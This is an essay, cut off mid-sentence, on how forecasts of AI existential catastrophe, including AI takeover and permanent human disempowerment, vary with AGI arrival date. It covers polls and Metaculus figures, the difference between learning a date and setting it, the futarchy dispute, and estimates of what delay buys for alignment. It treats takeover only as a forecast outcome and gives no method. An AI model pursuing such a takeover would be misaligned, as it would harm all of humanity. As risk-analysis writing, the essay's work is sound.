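# What an early AGI arrival date implies about the world it arrives in

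## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by AGI arrival date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Its arrival date is the year in which the first such system exists. Researchers who worry about AI have put a great deal of effort into guessing that year. They have put at least as much into estimating the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Such a loss includes worlds where people survive but AI systems have taken control of the future for good.

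A conditional forecast connects the risk of catastrophe to AGI's arrival date. It gives the probability of one thing supposing that another is true, for instance "a 60% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030". This forecast makes no claim about whether AGI will arrive in those years. Conditional forecasts avoid an ambiguity in unconditional ones. Someone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2032 at one in a million may expect no AGI by then, or may expect AGI and think it harmless, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

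Most estimates of AI risk carry either no date or one distant deadline. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records on prediction platforms, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% given AGI by 2070, with individual answers running from 4% to 98%. But a deadline of 2070 pools AGI in 2026 with AGI in 2069. Write C for catastrophe and T for the arrival date, and the pooled figure is

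P(C | T ≤ 2070) = Σ P(C | T = t) × P(T = t | T ≤ 2070),

where the sum runs over every year t up to 2070. The 38% is a weighted average, in other words, and it leaves open whether the group thought an early AGI more dangerous than a late one. To find that out one has to ask about each period separately.

### The 2022 thread

elifland's *Forecasting thread* (2022) did this. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, posted it in September 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, two sites where people discuss AI risk at length, and remarked that he knew of no earlier survey on how the risk varies with the date. He laid out five periods and gave two numbers for each.

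| AGI arrives | Lifland's risk of catastrophe | His chance of arrival in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% |
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 8% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 25% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 38% |

The weighted sum of the five risks is 50.45%, close to the 50% he had guessed for AI risk overall. Each risk is between 45% and 65%, so if he kept them fixed and changed only his beliefs about when AGI will arrive, his total would stay within that range. He wrote that these beliefs, which the field calls "timelines", mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

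Lifland's reasons start with the half of futures he expected to go well. In 10% of all futures, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) turns out not to be very hard, common-sense effort is enough, and AGI's arrival date makes little difference. In another 20%, people solve alignment through hard technical work, with weaker AIs helping to align stronger ones. A later date probably helps in these futures, mainly because the research field has longer to grow, though he added that under some assumptions a longer wait might mean less time with the strong systems that are most useful to study.

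The last 20% also needs governance and coordination to slow things down, and he was unsure whether a later date would help or hurt there, because a delay could leave developers who care nothing for alignment in the lead. He leaned slightly towards later being better, because later dates are "probably associated with more warning shots", meaning accidents bad enough to frighten people and small enough to recover from. This reason depends on what we could infer from a late date, unlike time for research, which a delay would cause.

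Readers then entered their own figures in the thread's poll. The table shows a selection of their answers, in per cent, with the median of all votes in the last row. Between 39 and 42 people voted on each period; one person who voted twice is counted once.

| Forecaster | Before 2025 | 2025–2029 | 2030–2039 | 2040–2059 | 2060 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95 | 90 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
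| Habryka | 92 | 92 | 89 | 87 | – |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73 | 53 | 41 | 30 | 28 |
| sbowman | 25 | 18 | 15 | 35 | 45 |
| Katja Grace | – | 12 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Quintin Pope | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Median vote | 87 | 74 | 65 | 46 | 34 |

The forecast difference is a forecaster's estimated probability of AI catastrophe if AGI arrives early (2025–2029) minus their estimate if it arrives late (2040–2059). It is 40 percentage points for Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI 2027 scenario, 23 for Greenblatt, 10 for Lifland, 4 for Grace and 2 for Pope. The median vote is 28 points lower for late arrival than for early arrival.

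How worried forecasters are is largely separate from how much they think the arrival date matters. Habryka's and Pope's estimates both barely change with the date, but they are more than 80 percentage points apart in every period that both answered. How much the date appears to matter to a forecaster also depends on the scale used. Between 2025–2029 and the period after 2060, Grace's risk estimate falls to a third of its starting value and Kokotajlo's falls to a little over half, so the date matters more to Grace when measured by the ratio of probabilities. It matters more to Kokotajlo when measured by odds, because Kokotajlo's odds fall from 9 to 1 to even, a factor of nine, while Grace's fall by a factor of about 3.3.

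The view that earlier AGI is worse is common among these voters but not universal. In sbowman's unusual forecast, the risk falls until the 2030s and then triples, ending well above where it began. Another voter, matthew.vandermerwe, put the risk at 36% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029 and 63% if it arrives after 2060. Neither voter explained their forecast in the thread.

Under Lifland's LessWrong copy of the thread, a voter, apparently Kokotajlo, explained why a late date might look bad. His risk figures for the last two periods had come out higher than he expected. He had often said that things would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, two researchers with longer timelines, were right about the dates. But supposing that AGI arrives in 2042 is different from supposing that they were right. He expected AGI much sooner, so for him a 2042 arrival was partly evidence that something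 strange had happened. His example was a frightening accident in 2025, followed by a ban that lasts fifteen years until North Korea builds AGI anyway. By then computing power would be cheap and would have piled up unused (an overhang), and he expected AI to advance faster once somebody broke the ban. He said he was "very unconfident" in his risk figure for late arrival.

This seems to be the most useful remark in the thread, because it implies that two people answering the same conditional question may be imagining quite different worlds. "AGI in 2045" describes an ordinary future to a forecaster who always expected AGI around then, but to one who expected it in 2028, it describes a future in which AI development at some point stopped going as expected. The two could agree completely about how extra years would help and still give different forecasts.

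The poll's voters were self-selected and came from forums whose regulars are far more worried about AI than most people or most AI researchers. Kokotajlo voted twice because he didn't realise that the two forums shared one poll, and Sharmake and Sharmake Farah may well be the same person. Some voters didn't answer for every period, so the medians for different periods come from slightly different groups.

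The definition of AGI also affects both the forecast date and the risk. On 17 September 2022 a reader asked Lifland which definition he was using, and the thread has no reply. Lifland said elsewhere in the discussion that a first misaligned AGI might not be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, especially if AGI is defined weakly. A voter using a weak definition would place AGI earlier and might judge its arrival less dangerous, so the probabilities in that voter's row would vary less across arrival dates for reasons unrelated to timing.

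### The Metaculus question

In October 2022 Kokotajlo wrote in the thread that its subject had become a question on Metaculus, a site that combines probabilities from the public into a community forecast. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) uses the same five periods, except that the last one ends in 2099. In November 2025 the community forecast of existential risk was 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. The forecast for the period up to the end of 2024, which passed without AGI, was also 50%.

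Lifland lowered his estimate by five points at every step, whereas nearly all of the decline on Metaculus comes before 2040, after which the curve is flat. The Metaculus forecasters may believe that about fifteen years of preparation is enough and that more would add little. But the curve would look the same if they thought that very early AGI carries a special danger, such as a race, that will have passed by the 2040s.

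The forecasts are also hard to check. Metaculus has scheduled the resolution for 2 January 2125. AGI can first arrive only once, so at most one of the five forecasts will ever be tested, and a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If AGI came in the 2030s and no catastrophe followed, that would favour a forecaster who had given a 28% chance of catastrophe over one who had given 50% by a ratio of 0.72 to 0.50, or 1.44 to 1.

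The incentives are worse still. Scoring rules normally make honesty the best policy. Under the Brier score, for example, the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the risk is q and writes down p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. Now suppose that nobody is around to hand out scores after a catastrophe, or that nobody cares. The first term disappears. What remains is (1 − q)p², and this is smallest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. Somebody playing for points should therefore answer zero for every period. (A catastrophe that leaves survivors could be scored in principle, but it is hard to picture the website still running.) That the community forecast for 2025–2029 sits at 50% suggests that most participants ignore the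 points and treat the question as an opinion poll.

Another Metaculus question gives some idea of how much forecasts depend on the wording and the participants. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) drew 142 forecasters, whose combined forecast in October 2025 was 2%. The five-year window must explain part of the gap between 2% and 50%, but probably not much, because the site's forecast that AI will cut the human population below 5,000 at any time before 2100 was also 2%. The word "extinct" explains more of it, since an existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of control with people still alive. Greenblatt has guessed that extinction follows an AI takeover about a quarter of the time. Treating the whole 50% as takeover and applying his fraction gives 12.5%, still about six times the 2% forecast. Different participants and the pull towards zero, neither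 of which has anything to do with AGI, presumably account for the rest.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Lifland's exercise with new figures since. People have mostly published forecasts of dates and risks without saying how the risk depends on the date. In June 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander also gave a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop would want to eliminate humanity, but did not split that figure by AGI arrival date.

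Astral Codex Ten estimated that the chance of doom would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. That difference is sizeable relative to its overall estimate of the risk, but the teams also differ in quality and resources, so the effect of extra time alone must be smaller.

In a small survey from February 2026, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The respondents were 59 leaders and thinkers in work on existential risk who were about to attend the same meeting. They gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI (median 2033) and their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before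 2100 (median 25%). The survey defined AGI as able to automate over 90% of all jobs, including physical ones, which pushed some of the dates later.

Even that 6% comes from comparing different people, not from comparing the same person's forecasts for early and late arrival. Someone who is generally alarmed about AI may expect it to be both sooner and deadlier without thinking that an early date would make it deadlier.

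Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, reports that people sometimes argue for concentrating effort on short timelines because they think the risk of an AI takeover is higher in them. The view that early AGI is more dangerous therefore now influences decisions about where to spend money and careers, but the numbers behind it still date mostly from 2022.

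### What forecasters attach to a date

An exchange from 2022 covers why someone might expect an early AGI to be more dangerous in more depth than the polls do. Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. In the comments, he put the chance of a "singularity", an explosive acceleration of technology and growth, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and asked whether shorter timelines should change any of his disagreements.

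Christiano had also said that transformative AI was more likely to take years than decades, which puzzled one reader. He explained that he meant a different period, usually called takeoff. He measures it from when AI already has a large effect on the world, such as raising GDP by 10% or automating a significant fraction of knowledge work, to something like an economy that doubles every year or two. One can expect this period to be short even if one expects a long wait before it begins.

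Another commenter, responding to the original question, thought most of the disagreements would survive, but that somebody who moved from 15% to 50% on a singularity by 2030 should change their mind about many other things. They should expect a faster takeoff, concentrated in fewer hands, with less competent governments and society and less effective attempts at coordination and policy. They should also expect less progress on alignment and on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), a lower chance of a really useful warning shot, and a significantly higher probability of doom.

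He then described the slow future he thought Christiano had in mind. In 2035, humans are still in charge and oversee huge bureaucracies of cheap, clever AI systems that lack a few crucial skills. Minor disasters have served as warnings, policymakers know the arguments, treaties probably exist, and ten times as many first-rate alignment researchers have at least five years of experience. The singularity is still more than five years off. He gave that world a better than even chance of turning out fine. The extra years explain only part of those odds, which also depend on the missing skills and instructive disasters that accompany the later date and that waiting alone would not produce.

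Someone who put 50–55% on a singularity by 2030 later replied that he accepted only some of the items on such a list. He agreed that an early date implies a faster takeoff and fewer useful warning shots. But he expected governments and the public to become much more concerned once AI started automating a lot of work, whether or not that happened early. He also thought that most of the value of alignment research would come very near the singularity, whenever it happened. On his view, an early date therefore loses much less of the value of safety research than the number of lost years would suggest.

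## Learning the date versus setting the date

There are two ways to suppose that AGI comes early. One is to imagine learning that the first AGI appeared in 2029 and work out what kind of world would have produced that date. The other is to imagine that somebody brings AGI forward to 2029 in the world as it is now, so that only the date and its consequences change. Lifland's poll and the Metaculus question asked people to do the first, but working out what difference extra time would make requires the second.

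The two answers can be far apart. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that people with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials, in which researchers assign the vitamin at random, suggest that taking it might slightly reduce the risk of death. A life insurer can use the 56% figure to predict deaths, but someone deciding whether to take the vitamin should look at the trials.

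As before, C is catastrophe and T is the arrival date. P(C | T = early) is the probability of catastrophe once we learn that AGI came early. P(C | do(T = early)) is the probability of catastrophe if something outside the usual course of events sets the date to early. The "do" is standard notation in causal inference, the part of statistics about cause and effect. It removes the influence that other facts normally have on the date but keeps the date's influence on what follows.

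Now let E be a fact that affects both the date and the risk, such as how easy AGI is to build. Such a fact is a common cause. If E is the only one, the two probabilities are

P(C | T = early) = Σ P(C | T = early, E = e) × P(E = e | T = early)

P(C | do(T = early)) = Σ P(C | T = early, E = e) × P(E = e),

where each sum runs over the possible values e. The risk within each type of world is the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. Learning that AGI came early is a reason to believe more strongly in the worlds that tend to produce early dates. Setting the date gives no information about which world this is, so the forecaster's original beliefs about E stand.

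The forecast difference, P(C | T = early) − P(C | T = late), then splits exactly into two parts:

effect of the date = Σ [P(C | early, e) − P(C | late, e)] × P(e)

change in the mix of worlds = Σ P(C | early, e) × [P(e | early) − P(e)] − Σ P(C | late, e) × [P(e | late) − P(e)].

The second part is zero if E has no bearing on the date, or if, for a given date, every type of world is equally dangerous.

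### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. AGI is easy to build in some worlds and hard in others, and the easy worlds are more dangerous no matter when AGI arrives.

| | Easy worlds | Hard worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that AGI arrives early | 80% | 20% |
| Risk if it arrives early | 40% | 20% |
| Risk if it arrives late | 35% | 15% |

In either type of world, an early date adds 5 percentage points to the risk.

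An easy world with early AGI has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and a hard world with early AGI has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the probability of early arrival is 0.44. Someone who learns that AGI will arrive early should put the chance of an easy world at 0.32/0.44, or 72.7%, and the risk at 0.727 × 40% + 0.273 × 20% = 34.5%. Late arrival has a probability of 0.56, of which easy worlds contribute 0.08. Someone who learns that AGI will arrive late should therefore put the chance of an easy world at 0.08/0.56, or 14.3%, and the risk at 0.143 × 35% + 0.857 × 15% = 17.9%. The two risk estimates differ by 16.7 points, calculated from unrounded figures.

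Setting the date leaves the weights at 0.4 and 0.6. The risk is then 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28% for an early date and 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 15% = 23% for a late one, a gap of 5 points. The other 11.7 points, about 70% of the forecast difference, arise because learning the date changes the weights. Learning of an early date raises the estimate 6.5 points above 28%, and learning of a late date lowers it 5.1 points below 23%.

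We can test whether a gap measures an effect by assuming there is no effect and checking whether the gap disappears. Anders_H (2015) suggests this test in the comments on *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. Here, that means setting the risk at 40% in easy worlds and 20% in hard worlds, whatever the date. The forecasts still differ by 11.7 points, even though moving the date would no longer change the risk.

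The sign can also be wrong. Suppose the risk in easy worlds is 40% if AGI arrives early and 45% if it arrives late, and the risk in hard worlds is 10% early and 15% late. An early date is then safer by 5 points in both, but the forecaster who learns the date still puts the risk at 31.8% for early arrival and 19.3% for late. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. I would be surprised if anyone's real beliefs about AGI looked quite like this, but a higher risk forecast conditional on early AGI doesn't rule out this pattern.

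The split was simple because the date had the same 5-point effect in both types of world. If an early date instead added 10 points in easy worlds and nothing in hard ones, the average effect over the prior would be 4 points. It would be 7.3 points over the worlds where AGI comes early, since most of those are easy, and 1.4 points over the worlds where it comes late. All three are correct averages for the effect of setting the date, but they apply to people who know different things when they act. The formula above uses the average over the prior.

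Two forecasts aren't enough to work out the effect of setting the date. The 28-point drop in the median vote in Lifland's poll is consistent with an effect of 28 points, zero or less than zero. Separating that effect from what the date indicates about the type of world would require each voter's beliefs about the types of world and the risk within each type, which the poll didn't collect.

### Common causes and mediators

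The example has one common cause and labels it. A real forecaster starts with a long list of facts that tend to go with an early date and has to decide which of them to hold fixed. Small causal diagrams help, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Ease of building AGI belongs in a diagram like this:

arrival date ← ease of building AGI → catastrophe

The ease of the problem influences when AGI arrives and, separately, how dangerous it is. Moving the date would not make the problem any easier or harder, so ease should stay fixed in the comparison. The amount of safety research that people finish before AGI belongs in a different diagram:

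arrival date → safety research finished → catastrophe

Finished research is a mediator, meaning that the date affects it and it in turn affects the risk. Holding it fixed leaves out that part of the date's effect on the risk.

Suppose that in the worked example the date affects the risk only by changing how often safety research is completed. The research is left badly incomplete three times in four if AGI arrives early and one time in four if it arrives late, and incomplete research adds 10 percentage points to the risk. In easy worlds the risk is then 42.5% with incomplete research and 32.5% without, which gives the table's 40% for early arrival and 35% for late. In hard worlds it is 22.5% and 12.5%. A forecaster who looks only at easy worlds with incomplete research finds a risk of 42.5% whether the date is early or late, and the date makes no difference within the other three groups either.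 After adjusting for both ease and research, the forecaster would therefore conclude that the date doesn't matter. But moving it from early to late would still cut the risk by 5 points, because researchers would finish more often.

Adjusting for everything correlated with an early date is a mistake. The usual rule, given by Dynomight (2022) in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, is to control for facts upstream of both the decision and the outcome, but for none downstream. Dynomight adds that this is "usually hard and sometimes literally impossible".

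With AGI, one word can cover both kinds of fact. Competition between developers may bring AGI forward, which makes it a common cause. But if AGI arrives early, developers who would have merged or made a truce by 2045 may still be competing, which makes competition a mediator. It helps to specify when the competition takes place. Competition in 2026 can stay fixed because no later change to the arrival date can alter it, but competition in the final year before AGI has to be free to change with the date.

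### The dispute over conditional prediction markets

People have argued at length about the difference between learning a fact and setting it, in a dispute over whether betting markets can choose policies. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests a probability of about 12%. A conditional market works the same way but refunds every bet unless a stated condition comes true. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed running a conditional market for each option a government or company is considering and choosing the one with the best forecast outcome. He called this futarchy. A company's board, for instance, could compare the share price traders expect if it dismisses the chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't.

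Traders win or lose money only if the condition comes true, so they have reason to estimate P(outcome | decision), but the board wants P(outcome | do(decision)). Anders_H showed the difference with a hypothetical American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, held while Kim Jong-un is threatening a nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and everybody knows that the choice of president affects nothing in any of them. Kim keeps power in four states. Clinton and Bush win two each, and an attack follows in one of Clinton's and one of Bush's. In the other three states, Kim falls and no attack follows. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two.

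Clinton therefore wins in three states, one of which has an attack, so the risk if she wins is 1/3. Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack, so the risk if he wins is 1/4. Traders would price the attack higher under Clinton because her victory is a sign that Kim survived. But the risk is 2/7 whichever candidate the voters install. The prior probability that Kim is in power is 4/7, and the risk under either president is 1/2 with Kim in power and zero without him, which gives 1/2 × 4/7 = 2/7.

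Anders_H considered making this correction with separate markets for each state of the common cause, but the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of common causes. Ten yes-or-no causes, for example, have 1,024 possible combinations. A commenter, Ilya, replied that the calculation can stay manageable if the causal diagram has few enough arrows.

Dynomight's 2022 essay gives an example from a real market, where traders bet internet points. They put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and their other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the gap was probably due to the no-fly zone itself, which could certainly start a wider war. But a declaration might also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than anyone had realised, and such leaders might escalate in other ways,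 such as by sending tanks.

A declaration in June can be evidence about a nuclear launch in December, even though the launch can't cause the declaration. In the essay's example, a billionaire buys a company and is rumoured to hate its chief executive enough to ruin the firm out of spite. Firing the chief executive next month would then be bad news about the share price in two years, even if the chief executive is terrible, because it would make the rumour more likely to be true. Similarly, a catastrophe after AGI can't have caused AGI to arrive when it did, but a common cause could still explain the forecast difference.

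#### Letting the market decide

Anders_H thought that futarchy would work in theory if everyone committed in advance to do whatever the market recommends, because no billionaire's private motive could then influence the decision. Dynomight's 2025 essay disputes this with the example of a bent coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. A contract that pays a dollar on heads should cost 40 cents. But if the seller will scan the coin first and refund the money unless heads is more likely than tails, the bet goes ahead only with the 60% coin, so the contract is worth 60 cents. A market that decides whether to flip the coin acts as a less accurate scanner. As long as other traders know something about the coin, a bet that goes ahead is more likely to involve the 60% coin, so the contract is worth more than 40 cents.

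This can put the options in the wrong order. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it's the heads coin. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. A is the better coin, but a trader who expects others to discover the truth about B should pay more for B. If B is the heads coin, its price rises, the flip goes ahead and the trader wins. If B is the tails coin, its price falls and the trader gets a refund.

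Dynomight also offered a proof that no payout rule fixes this. The proof considers a market that refunds all bets whenever its final price is below some cut-off. Two traders might agree about how likely a refund is and about everything that happens if bets stand, but disagree about the outcome if bets are refunded. Any payout rule gives both the same expected return, so they would bid the same amount even though their overall expectations of the outcome differ. A reader, Baram Sosis, found that one assumption was too weak, and Dynomight strengthened it. Another reader objected that the proof covers a single market with a fixed cut-off, whereas with two coins a second market prices the option that the first one cancels. That reader also thought futarchy only has to pick the better option, which it might do even with inaccurate prices. The first objection seems to me to limit the proof quite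 a lot, though the two-coin example doesn't depend on the proof.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, then ran an actual two-coin market, with the truth about coin B scheduled to come out 24 hours before the close. Traders moved B to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Dynomight claimed victory in a blog post that August. Because prices were accurate once the truth about B was out, the post also described a version in which each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth comes out. In that version, the distortion can last until the decision.

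The newsletter article calls the set-up an artificial edge case and likens citing it to discrediting republics by pointing at a gerrymandered map. Decision-makers rarely know the exact odds of their options or arrange for a secret to come out just before they choose. The article also reports a second experiment, in which moves chosen by conditional markets beat a human opponent 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors. A one-game margin is very little evidence, and even a good record of choosing moves wouldn't show that the prices measured effects.

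#### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both of Dynomight's designs produce badly biased prices. He blames a sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then uses that information to decide. His slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, already list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

In his analysis of Bailey's market, he assumes that the market still picks the wrong coin with probability α after the truth about B is revealed. A trader who buys B at price U gains 1 − U if B is the heads coin and the market picks it, and loses U if B is the tails coin and the market picks it by mistake. The trader breaks even when 0.59(1 − α)(1 − U) = 0.41αU. If α is one half, the revelation is useless and U is 59 cents, the unbiased price. A price of 90 cents corresponds to an α of about 14%, and the price approaches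 a dollar as errors become rarer.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives the general principle that conditional and causal estimates differ only when whoever decides uses information that the market prices lack. People with inside information should therefore be free to trade, and the organisers should announce the decision time just before it arrives. If nobody knows when that will be, the organisers can run a separate market for each possible time, with waiting as one of the options. An organisation can also randomly reject, say, 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted, which gives a fair estimate of what happens without them.

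A commenter on Dynomight's essay, apparently So8res, offered another defense of futarchy. A trader who makes an inflated bid for coin B is relying on someone else having found out the truth, and that reasoning fails when the trader's own bid tips the decision. Someone who accidentally pushes a 40% coin from 40 to 51 cents with five minutes left should sell, rather than conclude that other traders must know something. On this view, prices for unlikely options can be far too high while the best option still has the highest price. Dynomight agreed that a trader who knows they are last has reason to bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second. The debate continued in January 2026, when *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argued that putting the market in charge doesn't remove the bias.

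### A date nobody chooses

Hanson's principle applies very well to AGI, whatever one thinks of futarchy. Many people influence the arrival date, but nobody picks it, and it depends partly on facts that forecasters don't have, such as how much computing power AGI requires and whether today's methods are enough. Some of those facts plausibly affect the risk too. A hidden fact that comes out late and determines the result may be contrived in a coin market, but it is normal for AGI. The sequence Hanson warns about is unavoidable here, because people make forecasts before the difficulty of the problem gradually becomes clear, and the date follows from that difficulty.

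His first remedy carries over in part. No insider knows how hard AGI is, but forecasters can learn more about it, which narrows the gap between learning the date and setting it. In the worked example, if the prior probability of an easy world rises from 40% to 95%, the forecast difference falls from 16.7 points to 8.2, while the effect of the date stays at 5. If forecasters were certain which type of world they were in, the two would be equal. Forecast differences can therefore vary between people just because some are surer than others about how hard AGI is.

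Announcing the moment of decision doesn't help, and nobody can choose the arrival date at random. But a forecaster can imagine an accident that would have roughly the same effect as a random choice. An earthquake that closed the main chip factories for several years would delay AGI and reveal almost nothing about how easy AGI is to build. Asking for the risk after such a delay comes closer to measuring the effect of the date than asking about "AGI in 2045". However, a chip shortage has consequences of its own, and other ways of moving the date would have different ones.

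So8res's defence doesn't apply here because it depends on a trader whose bid changes the decision, and an entry in a poll doesn't make AGI arrive in 2029. The defence also covers only choosing the best option. A board choosing between two executives only needs to know which is better, but someone comparing early and late AGI wants to know how large the difference is, and So8res concedes that the prices of unlikely options can be wrong.

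Dynomight's proof has a close parallel, even without a betting market. In the worked example, the 28% risk from setting an early date is an average over two groups. In 44% of cases AGI would have come early anyway, with a risk of 34.5%. In the other 56% it would have come late, and bringing it forward would produce a risk of 22.9%. If AGI arrives early, the outcome is at least some evidence about the 34.5% figure. No outcome is direct evidence about the 22.9% figure, because in those cases AGI arrives late and nobody sees what an early arrival would have done. Forecasters who disagree about that figure can only compare their reasons for thinking the missing years would have mattered.

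## What extra time does by itself

Suppose an accident moves AGI from 2029 to 2034 without making it any easier or harder to build. Safety researchers get five more years to work, and more people have time to join them. Governments can pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties. Everybody also has longer to watch AI systems weaker than AGI, whose failures people can survive and learn from.

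A growing research field does more work in its later years. A hypothetical field that starts with 100 people and grows by 20% a year does 744 researcher-years of work in five years and 2,596 in ten, so doubling the time gives it 3.5 times the work. Results would probably grow more slowly than the amount of work. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that researchers may solve the easiest problems first and that each person may contribute less as the field grows. If results grow only with the square root of work, doubling the time gives 1.9 times the results.

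McAleese also expects people to join because the problem will seem more urgent. That part of the growth depends on AGI looking close, so fewer people than expected might join if a delay made AGI look remote. Governments may waste the time too. A war between major powers, or worse relations between them, would make an agreement on AI harder, and both are more likely to happen during a longer wait.

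McAleese thinks developers could reach superintelligence by trial and error, while making it safe may take foresight and planning. Practice on weaker systems lets safety researchers learn by trial and error too, if the lessons carry over.

Researchers who experiment on one kind of AI learn less if developers build AGI from another, and the further away AGI is, the harder it is to know which kind to study. *AI pause will likely backfire* objects to a moratorium on these grounds, arguing that it would force researchers to test their ideas on models no better than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A pause today would leave them with much stronger models, so the objection is weaker now, but it still applies to abilities that the strongest permitted model lacks.

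### A guess of one point a year

McAleese tried to estimate how extra time before superintelligence affects total existential risk. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, and total existential risk covers every source of catastrophe, not just AI.

McAleese first estimated the risk if somebody had built superintelligence in 2022. He thought it might be 90% or higher with no alignment work at all. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI this century at about 10%, but Ord assumed that humanity would make a serious effort to reduce it. Only a little of that effort had happened by 2022, so McAleese chose 50%, between the two estimates, and called it "very uncertain".

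He then guessed, without using any measurement of alignment progress, that each year of alignment work reduces the risk by about one percentage point. He described this as a "bottom-up" estimate that agrees with a "top-down" one, in which the whole problem takes about 50 years to solve. But a 50% risk that falls by one point a year reaches zero after 50 years, so the second estimate restates the first and doesn't support it.

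The straight line is also a guess. McAleese expected easy problems to run out, which would make early years more valuable, but he also expected the field to grow and its work to become more relevant, which would make later years more valuable. He assumed these effects roughly cancel. He is right that even uneven progress has an average rate, but an average over 50 years is weak evidence about the five years after 2029.

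To see whether a year's wait is worth a point, McAleese compared it with the dangers people face while waiting. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, lasts as long as the world remains vulnerable to it, so the total risk grows every year. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and delaying the transition doesn't by itself increase it. McAleese took his figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*.

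| Source of existential catastrophe | Kind of risk | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes together | State | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | State | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | Step | 1 in 30 |
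| Other human-made risks | Step | 1 in 50 |
| AI | Step | 1 in 10 |

The state risks add up to about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 300 times less than the one point that a year of alignment work is supposed to gain. At that rate, waiting 1,000 years would add only about 3 points. Even if McAleese's estimate of the rate were a hundred times too low, waiting another year would still reduce the total risk.

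Step risks from other technologies are much larger. The three in the table combine to about 8% if they are independent, which is close to Ord's figure for AI. An aligned superintelligence might prevent them, so one could argue for building it first and facing one dangerous transition instead of several. McAleese calls this reordering and objects that it leaves less time for alignment work. He would rather slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which Bostrom named differential technological development.

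His figures allow a rough answer to how much waiting would have to achieve. Suppose that an aligned superintelligence would remove all the other step risks, and that waiting means going through every one of them first. Building it at once gives a 50% chance of survival. Waiting gives a 91.6% chance of surviving the other technologies, multiplied by the chance of then surviving AI. The wait pays off once

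0.916 × (1 − AI risk) > 0.50,

that is, once the AI risk has fallen below 45.4%. At a point a year, that takes less than five years. At a tenth of a point a year, it takes 46 years.

McAleese argued that an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth was good enough, because existential risks differ from one another by far more than that. This holds for asteroids and nuclear war, but the example shows that it doesn't hold for engineered pandemics. The starting figure also matters. If the AI risk starts at 10%, it has to fall to 1.7% before the wait is worthwhile. That drop would take more than eight years at one percentage point a year, and it may be harder to achieve.

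### Where the extra year falls

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long to wait under many assumed starting risks and yearly rates of safety progress, but does not measure those rates. He counts only the interests of people alive today, so the main drawback of waiting is that about 170,000 of them die every day, mostly of causes that an aligned superintelligence might cure. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it.

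In that model, it makes sense to wait as long as

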